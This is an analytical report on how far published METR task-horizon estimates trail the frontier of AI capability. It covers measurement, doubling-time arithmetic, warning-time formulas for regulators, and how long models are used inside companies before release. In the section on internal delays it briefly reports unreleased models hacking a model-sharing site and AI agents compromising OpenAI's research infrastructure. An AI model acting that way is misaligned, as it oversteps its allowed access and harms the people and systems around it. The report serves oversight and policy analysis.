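# How far published task-horizon estimates trail the frontier of AI capability

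## What a published task horizon is and how it is measured

A task horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. The best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, and they mostly concern software work. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

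The frontier is the most capable model at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it. METR's estimates cover only models that the public can already use, so on the day an estimate is published, the frontier's horizon is probably longer than the published one. How much longer depends on how late the estimate is and how fast horizons are growing.

### Timing people on the tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues began with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The shortest 66 are single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each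 meant to take an expert eight hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a financial testing tool about thirtyfold by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

METR timed paid professionals, who had about five years' relevant experience on average, as they did these tasks. For the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary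 average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timing. For each RE-Bench problem, they fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on it.

These people were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. On the web page where it posts its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need a fraction of that time.

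METR has had to keep adding longer tasks as models improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to version 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By May, the best models' horizons were too long for that suite too, and METR posted a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR needed those new tasks to estimate a horizon of 27 hours.

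### From passes and failures to a number of hours

A language model only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. The agent gets broadly the same instructions and tools as the people did. It attempted each task about eight times in the original study, and METR's more recent description of its procedure gives six attempts. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark to match human performance, so an agent that completes most of the task usually fails.

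Agents pass nearly all the very short tasks and fewer of the longer ones. METR summarises each model's results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks lengthen:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$. The fit finds two numbers for each model, $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two changes the expression inside $\sigma$ by the same amount as going from one hour to two. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks so that one kind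 of problem doesn't dominate.

The formula is easier to read when turned into odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

From this one can read off the horizon at any success rate, as METR did in a technical note of March 2026. At 80% the odds are four to one, which gives

$$h_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

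Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that performed best in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 is about four times 15, so $\beta$ is close to 1 and the odds of success are approximately $h/t$. On a four-hour task, the odds are about 59 to 240, a success rate of about 20%.

Other models have flatter curves. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.6. A model with a twelve-hour horizon can therefore still have a predicted failure rate of about one in five on tasks that take little more than an hour. The 80% horizon is the more relevant figure for anyone who needs reliable work.

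The curve rests on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a more flexible relationship. The assumption held up fairly well over most of the range. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, though, difficulty for AI barely rose, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That flat stretch is far below the horizons of current models, so it matters more for the history of the trend than for the newest figures.

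### What the hours do not mean

A 27-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might also spend several days on a thousand separate one-hour problems, but METR would still count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split the work up and run it in parallel. A task is long in METR's sense when its parts depend on each other, as when each fix to a complicated program exposes the next fault.

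The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon alone therefore does not show which jobs of a given length a user can safely hand over to the model.

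A task horizon also measures performance on a particular kind of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs are messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, even after accounting for length, but the study did not find that progress on them was slower. In the November 2026 update, METR tried tasks that call for more judgment and asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software problems that can be checked automatically can still perform poorly on work that calls for more judgment.

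### The trend, and the dates on the chart

METR's best-known chart plots each model's horizon against time, and the horizons rise roughly exponentially. The doubling time, $D$, is the number of months in which the frontier's horizon doubles. Researchers have to infer it from released models, since those are the ones with published horizons. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for models released between 2019 and early 2025, and found a doubling time of 212 days, or about 7 months. In the January 2026 revision, METR found a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months. A 7-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little over three each year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about ten.

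Those figures do not establish a steady acceleration, because the 7-month figure covers six years and the 4.3-month figure covers only the later part of them. Over the whole period, the January revision still gave a doubling time of 196 days, because METR had not re-tested the oldest models and carried their earlier estimates over. Some of the change also came from the new task suite. On the old suite, models since 2023 had shown a doubling every 165 days. On the new one, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. GPT-4's revised horizon was about three and a half minutes, so the recent trend also begins with the range of task lengths that Fithian found unusually easy to cross. When METR kept only models from 2024 onwards, the January data gave a doubling time of 89 days, a faster pace than the one it reported in November.

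Horizons have clearly grown faster since 2023 than before, and have recently doubled roughly every three to four and a half months. This growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

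Kwa and colleagues plot each model on the chart's horizontal axis at its release date, which they define as the day its developer first announced it publicly. The developer's staff may have been using the model for some time before then. METR publishes a horizon only after the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. Running the tests and checking the results typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns that, with limited capacity, it may take longer or skip a model altogether. When the estimate is ready, METR plots it at the model's release date. Each model therefore appears to have been measured on the day it came out, and the chart doesn't show how long after release its estimate was published.

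If every model had spent the same number of months in use inside its company before release, plotting the models by first internal use instead of release date would move the whole trend line to the left without changing the doubling time. The line would then give a longer horizon for today.

The measurement lag, $L$, is the total time by which the best published estimate trails the frontier. It includes the internal lead, which is the months between a model's general use inside its company and its public release, and the publication delay, which is the time from that release until the model's horizon is published. The published estimate may also be too low for the model it describes, because of late elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through tools, instructions, a larger computing budget or further training, and people often find better ways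 to do it after the evaluator has finished testing.

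## How a delay turns into an understated horizon and lost warning

Suppose that the frontier's task horizon doubles every four months, and that a company builds a model called Alder. On 1 January, after testing by a small team, Alder goes into general use among the company's staff. The company releases it to the public on 1 March. On 1 April an evaluator publishes a horizon of 10 hours for Alder. On 1 July outside programmers find a better scaffold that raises the same model's horizon to 14 hours.

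The internal lead here is two months and the publication delay is one month, so someone reading the estimate on 1 April learns what the company's staff could use three months earlier. If the company had given the evaluator early access, the evaluator could have done some of its testing before March and published sooner after the release. But if it published horizons only for public models, as METR does, its estimate would still have come at least two months after staff could use the model.

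### From months to hours

The frontier moves on during those three months. Horizons multiply by 2 in one doubling time and by 4 in two. A lag of $L$ months contains $L/D$ doubling times, so over the lag the frontier's horizon multiplies by

$$2^{L/D}$$

This is the understatement factor, the frontier's horizon divided by the published one. For Alder, $L$ is 3 and $D$ is 4, so the lag is three quarters of a doubling time and the factor is $2^{0.75}$, or about 1.7. On 1 April the newest published horizon is 10 hours and the frontier's is about 17 hours.

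The same lag understates the horizon by a larger factor when horizons grow faster. The table gives this factor for doubling times of 7 months, from METR's original study, and 3.6 months, from its latest estimate.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

At the slower pace, a three-month lag makes the frontier's horizon about a third longer than the published one. At the faster pace, it is almost 80% longer, even if companies release models and evaluators test them as quickly as before. These ratios should also apply to the 80% horizon, since Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon.

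The formula treats the frontier as a smooth curve, but the frontier advances in steps as new models arrive. Suppose Alder's company is the only one at the frontier, and every four months it gives its staff a new model with twice the horizon of the last. On 1 April the frontier is still Alder, so the published estimate of 10 hours is right. On 1 May Alder's successor arrives, and the estimate is then too low by a factor of two. With several companies introducing models at different times, the steps are smaller and the smooth curve is more accurate.

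The lag also keeps growing after a horizon is published, until a newer estimate replaces it. If the next estimate comes two months after Alder's, the lag will by then have grown from three months to five, and the understatement factor from 1.7 to 2.4. The examples below all use the lag on publication day, when it is shortest.

### From hours to months

The better scaffold raised Alder's horizon from 10 hours to 14, a gain of a factor $g = 1.4$. Alder could have done this in January if anyone had known how to run it properly. To add the shortfall to the other delays, one has to express it in months, by asking how long the trend takes to multiply horizons by $g$. Calling that time $m$, we need $2^{m/D} = g$, and taking logarithms gives

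$$m = D \log_2 g$$

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings, so $\log_2 2$ is 1 and $\log_2 4$ is 2. A 1.4-fold gain is about 0.49 doublings, or about two months at a four-month doubling time. Alder's total lag is then five months, with two from internal use, one from publication and two from late elicitation. The understatement factor rises to 2.4, which puts the frontier on 1 April at about 24 hours.

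That total holds only if the better scaffold would help the company's newest internal model as much as it helped Alder. It might help less, because the company may have trained the newer model to do unaided what the scaffold made Alder do, such as checking its work before submitting it. The gain would then apply only to the older model, and including it in the lag would exaggerate how far ahead the frontier is.

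A given error in the horizon equals fewer months of progress when horizons grow faster. A 1.4-fold gain takes 3.4 months when horizons double every 7 months, but only 1.7 months when they double every 3.6. Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of calculation when they forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours). Starting from a doubling time of 218 days, they calculated that halving the horizon would delay the forecast arrival by one doubling time, or 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

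The formula should use a doubling time that holds for the horizons it is applied to. A doubling time fitted partly to the period when models were crossing the easy stretch that Fithian found may be too short for a model with a horizon of 10 or 20 hours. The formula would then convert a given gain in horizon into too few months.

### How much warning is left

Suppose a government has decided to impose tighter security on AI companies once a published horizon reaches 20 hours. This is its alarm level. It assumes that a model becomes dangerous at 80 hours, the danger level. The danger level is four times the alarm level, or two doublings, so the frontier takes eight months to get from one to the other. But the government doesn't see the alarm when the frontier reaches 20 hours. It sees it $L$ months later, and the warning time is what remains:

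$$\text{warning time} = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{danger level}}{\text{alarm level}}\right) - L$$

With a three-month lag, the government has five months to act, and with a five-month lag it has three. If it had set the alarm at 40 hours, the frontier would need only four months to reach the danger level. With a five-month lag, the warning time would then be minus one month, meaning the company's staff would have been using a dangerous model for a month before the alarm went off. The warning time is negative whenever the danger level is less than $2^{L/D}$ times the alarm level.

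Faster growth shortens the time between the two levels but doesn't shorten a calendar delay. If the doubling time is 7 months, two doublings take 14 months, so a three-month lag uses up about a fifth of that time and leaves 11 months. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, two doublings take 7.2 months, so the same lag uses up more than two fifths and leaves 4.2 months.

The formula counts warning time up to the day a dangerous model goes into use inside its company. That is the right endpoint for dangers that could arise before any public release. METR considered two of these in a November 2025 report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: AI that speeds up AI researchers' work more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people. The endpoint is too early for misuse by members of the public, which begins at release. The 20-hour model and the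 80-hour model each spend two months inside the company before release, so for public misuse the two internal periods cancel out. Only the one-month publication delay then reduces the warning, and the government has seven months.

### When an error cancels

Whether late elicitation reduces the warning depends on how the government arrived at 80 hours. Suppose it looked at what models with published horizons of about 10 hours could do, and judged that three more doublings on the evaluator's chart would be dangerous. If the evaluator keeps using its old scaffold, every published horizon is too low by the same factor of 1.4. A model published at 20 hours can manage 28, and one published at 80 can manage 112. The ratio between them is still four and the interval is still eight months, so the error cancels. Only the three months of calendar delay reduce the warning, which leaves five months.

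Suppose instead that the government based its 80-hour danger level on the threat. Perhaps it estimated that a skilled person would need 80 hours to carry out a certain cyberattack, and it wants to know when any model, run in any way, will be able to do that. The danger level is then a true 80 hours, but the alarm level is still on the evaluator's scale, so the frontier can really manage 28 hours when it reaches the alarm level. Growing from 28 to 80 hours, a factor of about 2.9, takes six months. The calendar delay uses up three of those months and leaves three months of warning, so the elicitation shortfall has shortened the warning by two months.

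In symbols, the alarm level $A$ and the danger level $K$ both become $g$ times larger when both are on the published scale, and

$$\frac{gK}{gA} = \frac{K}{A}$$

If the true horizon is $K$ and only $A$ has been published, the ratio is $K/(gA)$ and the warning time falls by $D \log_2 g$.

The same reasoning applies to errors unrelated to scaffolds. At a four-month doubling time, the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for errors in the human timings corresponds to almost five months, but it does not shorten the warning if both levels come from the same chart and the error affects all models equally.

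Errors don't always affect all models equally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. An error of that kind also distorts the ratio between the alarm level and the danger level. A new task suite can also put the two levels on different scales. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% under the revised suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which equals about two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Anyone who had set an alarm on the old suite would need to restate both levels before comparing them with horizons from the new one.

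### Waiting for the number or extending the trend

So far the government has waited for a published horizon to reach its alarm level. With both levels measured on the evaluator's scale, the frontier reaches 20 hours on 1 May, four months after Alder went into use. The company releases its 20-hour model on 1 July, and the evaluator publishes its estimate on 1 August. The frontier reaches 80 hours on the following 1 January, five months after that estimate appears.

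Another reader of the same chart could act sooner by extending the trend. On 1 April, this reader draws a line through the published horizons, each placed at its model's release date. Alder is at 10 hours on 1 March, so the line reaches 20 hours on 1 July. The reader can act on that date without waiting for the evaluator to test the 20-hour model and publish the result. That leaves six months of warning, one more than the government had.

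A line through release dates still leaves out the internal lead, because it gives the horizon of models released on a given day, and the company's staff have already been using those models for two months. A reader who knows about the two months can correct for this by moving the line two months earlier. The line then reaches 20 hours on 1 May, the true date, and the full eight months of warning are available.

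METR used its own data in this way in its November 2025 report. It resampled its results many times, estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from each sample, and projected the horizon forward about six months. It started each projection 60 days before the present, in case OpenAI had already been using similarly capable models internally. METR assumed the 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. At the 97.5th percentile, the projected horizon for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours, and it judged even 20 hours too short for either of the two dangers it was considering.

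METR also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend and make the projection wrong. Forecasts from the trend can go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says her median forecast in January was a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, and that by early March she found this much too conservative. Over that period, the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12.

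Like everyone else, a reader who extends the trend learns of such a break only when the horizon of a model that departs from the trend is published, so the full publication delay applies to that model. Extending the trend therefore saves the most time when progress is steady, and little or none when a single model jumps far ahead.

### When the lead changes

Moving the line two months earlier works only if the internal lead stays at two months. Let $H(t)$ be the frontier's horizon at time $t$, and let the lead be a constant $\ell$ months. A model released at time $t$ went into use at $t - \ell$, so the chart shows

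$$H(t-\ell) = H(t) \times 2^{-\ell/D}$$

A constant lead makes the chart too low by the same factor at every date, so the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

A growing lead makes progress look slower on the chart than it is. Suppose the true doubling time is 3.6 months and the lead grows from two months to five over a year of releases. Alder, with its 10-hour horizon, went into use on 1 January and was released on 1 March. A model released on 1 March of the next year went into use five months earlier, on 1 October. The two release dates are 12 months apart, but the models are separated by only nine months of progress. Nine months is 2.5 doublings, so the later model has a horizon of about 57 hours. The chart spreads those 2.5 doublings over 12 months, so the doubling time appears to be 4.8 months.

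More generally, if the lead grows by $r$ months for every month on the chart, the apparent doubling time is

$$D_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{D}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is 3/12, and 3.6 divided by 0.75 is 4.8. Had the lead stayed at two months, the model released on that second 1 March would have had a horizon of about 100 hours. The frontier itself would be at nearly 150 hours by then, so over the year the chart's understatement of it has grown from a factor of about 1.5 to about 2.6. A reader who kept subtracting two months would misjudge both the current level and the pace.

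A lead that shrinks by three months over the year has the opposite effect, making a 3.6-month doubling time look like 2.9 months. In the extreme case of a growing lead, companies stop releasing better models but keep improving the ones they use themselves. The lead then grows by a month every month, and the chart goes flat while the frontier keeps advancing at the same rate.

Late elicitation can also change the slope of the trend line. If the gain that an evaluator misses grows from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 1.6 over a year, a true doubling time of 3.6 months appears as about 4.1 months. A growing publication delay doesn't change the slope on a chart plotted by release date, but it leaves fewer data points in the most recent months.

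A chart of release dates looks the same whether progress has slowed or companies have started holding models back longer. Telling which has happened requires knowing when each company's staff began using each model.

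## How long models are used inside companies before release

AI companies seldom publish the date their staff began using a model. Anthropic has given an exact date for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. For most other recent models, the developers have confirmed that staff had the model before release but have not said for how long. Estimates of that period must therefore rely on the few known dates and on what a company has to do between having a usable model and selling it.

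### From a usable model to a public one

Staff can start using a model before its developer has finished training it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary on whether European law covers models that never leave the company, quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. Late in training, Anthropic let staff provisionally use several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training, and more of them adopted the model over time. Opus 4.6 therefore had no clear first day of general use, so any start date for its internal lead is partly a matter of choice.

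Some of the training left before release benefits customers more than staff. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that Anthropic can do AI research with a Claude that isn't especially good at making animated videos or slide decks. A product for the general public has to do those things well, but researchers can keep using the model for code while other staff train it in those skills.

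Safety testing also overlaps with internal use. Developers report their tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that it released on 9 June, reports that the company ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts and spent over a hundred hours of expert time checking the model's behaviour. METR and the UK AI Security Institute also tested it. Anthropic then sampled 886 uses of a nearly final version from its staff's everyday work and looked for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Those mistakes were a significant reason it concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. A company that judges a model this way needs its staff to use it for a while before deciding on a release.

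Safeguards against misuse mostly delay public access. Anthropic added new classifiers to Fable 5, programs that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. When a classifier detects a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Before the release, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos 5, the version with some of these safeguards lifted, for day-to-day research and engineering.

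OpenAI worked in a similar order on GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September 2026. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitored Astra for unauthorised behaviour inside the company, then based its monitoring of customers' use on that system.

A public release also requires interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, publicity and legal review, according to Patel. OpenAI had to prepare Astra for ChatGPT, its API, and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's own engineers can use a model without waiting for this work to be finished.

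Limited computing capacity can also delay a release, because chips that serve customers are not available for research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and this trade-off came up in ten of the interviews. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. A company that expects a return like this has a reason to give a new model to its own staff first, and to customers only when it has chips to spare.

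### Delays that reach the staff too

Companies have recently added safety checks before internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic waited 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff. It never released Mythos Preview to the public.

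OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 were much longer. They followed what the company calls the Hugging Face incident, in which unreleased AI models hacked a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company also shut down a service used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions.

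On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI then required staff to run Astra only in higher-security environments, which slowed work on the model. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

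OpenAI also introduced behavioural tests that Astra models had to pass before internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff could run them more widely as coding agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic made a comparable pause, stopping its higher-risk reinforcement learning on pre-release models for several weeks while it built new monitoring.

Such a pause lengthens the internal lead only if it comes after staff have started using the model. Alder, the invented model from the earlier examples, went into general use among staff on 1 January and reached the public on 1 March. If its developer had paused training for two weeks in December, both dates would have slipped by two weeks and the lead would still have been two months. If the pause had come in February, staff would have kept using the snapshot they already had while the public waited,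 and the lead would have grown to two and a half months. OpenAI has not published when Astra went into wider internal use, so it isn't clear which case its two-week pause more closely resembles.

### The dated cases

The table gives dates for nine models or pairs of models. "Documented" means the developer or a news report gave the date, and "inferred" means the date follows from other facts. A dash means no date is known.

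| Model | First known internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 (inferred) | – | March 2023 (documented) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late in training, no date | – | February 2026 (inferred) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before release, no date | – | April or May 2026 (inferred) |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release, no date | – | By May 2026 (inferred) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (documented) | 7 April 2026 (documented) | None |
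| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before release, no date | 9 June 2026, Mythos 5 (documented) | 9 June 2026, Fable 5 (documented) |
| GPT-5.6 | – | 2026, no date | By 3 September 2026 (inferred) |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 (inferred) | 3 September 2026 (documented) | From 4 September 2026 (documented) |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By mid-July 2026 (inferred) | None | None planned |

GPT-4 has the longest lead of any released model in the table, at six months, but it may have been in general use among OpenAI staff for less time than that. Pistillo writes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Field and colleagues describe OpenAI as having spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development, and a model that safety researchers are testing is not necessarily in wider use.

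Pistillo found that the system cards for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mention internal use before release. Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of Opus 4.7 substantially, and OpenAI referred to internal use of a non-final version of GPT-5.5. These passages establish that internal use preceded release, but not by how long.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic made it available to staff on 24 February and announced it on 7 April, 42 days later. In a passage reproduced in a forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company says it came to use the model quite broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. That sounds like general use. However, staff received an early version in February, and the model may have improved before April, so they may have had the finished version for less than 42 days before the announcement.

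Astra's dates are less precise. OpenAI was restricting its staff's work with the model on 7 August, 27 days before the launch, so some staff had been using it for at least about four weeks by then. Wider use as a coding agent may have begun later. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Sottiaux called Astra probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and wrote that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a product that had just gone on sale, so the post is weak evidence of how much faster the work went. It is better evidence that a product team had been using Astra for real work as well as testing it.

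OpenAI already had a newer model when it released Astra to the public. On 8 September, five days after the launch, it announced a mathematical result from what it described as a next-generation model, significantly more capable than Astra. The internal lead measures how long staff had a model before its public release, not how far ahead their newest model is. A company can therefore have a short lead on every release while its staff are always one model ahead.

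Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, alongside Mythos 5, for coding and other work. Staff were probably using it by 15 July, because the risk assessment Axios was reporting on covered the period up to that date, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 may never be released, as Anthropic told Axios that it is one of many exploratory models the company trains without intending to release them. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

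For an unreleased model like this, the useful measure is how long the public waits for an equally good one. By 3 September, OpenAI was comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released after Fable 5, and one of them may already have matched Model 2. The public therefore doesn't necessarily fall further behind the longer a model stays unreleased.

### Release to selected customers

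A company can also release a model only to chosen customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme let organisations that maintain important software use the model, but only for cybersecurity.

The delay depends on which users are counted. Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview 42 days after Anthropic's staff did. The public never got that model, but on 9 June, 105 days after staff first had it, the public got Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as Mythos 5, which scored modestly above Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index of general capability, so the public then had a slightly better model for most purposes. The public still had no equivalent for cybersecurity, because Fable 5 passes those requests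 to Opus 4.8.

Some subscribers got Astra about a day after its limited release began. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had it the next day, but only in the tools for coding and longer jobs, not in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced tasks such as writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited, and the company planned to loosen the restrictions for defenders over the following weeks.

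Some people outside the companies also had early access to these models. Anthropic shared snapshots of Mythos 5 with pilot users before 9 June, and OpenAI's launch announcement quotes a legal software company on its early testing of Astra. These users could form impressions of the models, but impressions from a few customers can't replace a published task-horizon estimate.

The internal lead, as defined here, runs until the public can use the model, so a limited release doesn't end it. Kwa and colleagues date a model by its developer's first public announcement, which for Mythos Preview would be 7 April. A reader who saw that date on a chart of horizons and took it as the start of public access would think the lead was six weeks, although it took 15 weeks for a comparable model to go on general sale.

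### Government action in 2026

The US government delayed public access to some AI models in 2026, in one case after they had been released. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These were presumably Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic restored the withdrawn models on 1 July.

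If so, the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, 127 days before public access to Fable 5 was restored. A comparable Anthropic model was on general sale for only three of those days. A chart that dates Fable 5 by its 9 June release doesn't show the interruption, but an evaluator that relies on public access might have had to stop testing until July.

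According to Lawfare, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By 3 September, the company was comparing Astra with the version of GPT-5.6 it already offered in ChatGPT and to programmers, so the restriction had ended by then. Such limits apply to customers and need not stop a company's own staff from using the model. A June executive order allowed up to 30 days of early government access, which could also lengthen the time staff have a model before customers do if a company delays its release to provide that access.

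### Whether the lead is growing

Patel expects the interval between internal use and release to grow, because the leading companies will have more to lose and less to gain from releasing models. Every release takes staff away from research, and the more AI speeds up that research, the more progress the company loses. Public opinion may also discourage releases. If each new model visibly threatens another group of jobs, a company may fear that releasing it will provoke the government, whereas using it privately attracts less attention. And if a company believes that the first to build a far more capable AI will earn vastly more, it has little reason to slow down for some extra revenue from today's model.

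Patel also points out that when progress is faster, the same interval before release covers more of it, which follows from the earlier arithmetic of lags. His prediction that the interval will grow is less certain because it rests on incentives, and some of the burdens he lists may shrink, since models that speed up research can also help write classifiers and interfaces. Patel doubts that companies will release models voluntarily, and he proposes requiring them to release each model before using it to build the next one.

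Reporting from inside the companies gives him some support. For *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios story published on 24 November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They also said that many employees no longer believed this was possible. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

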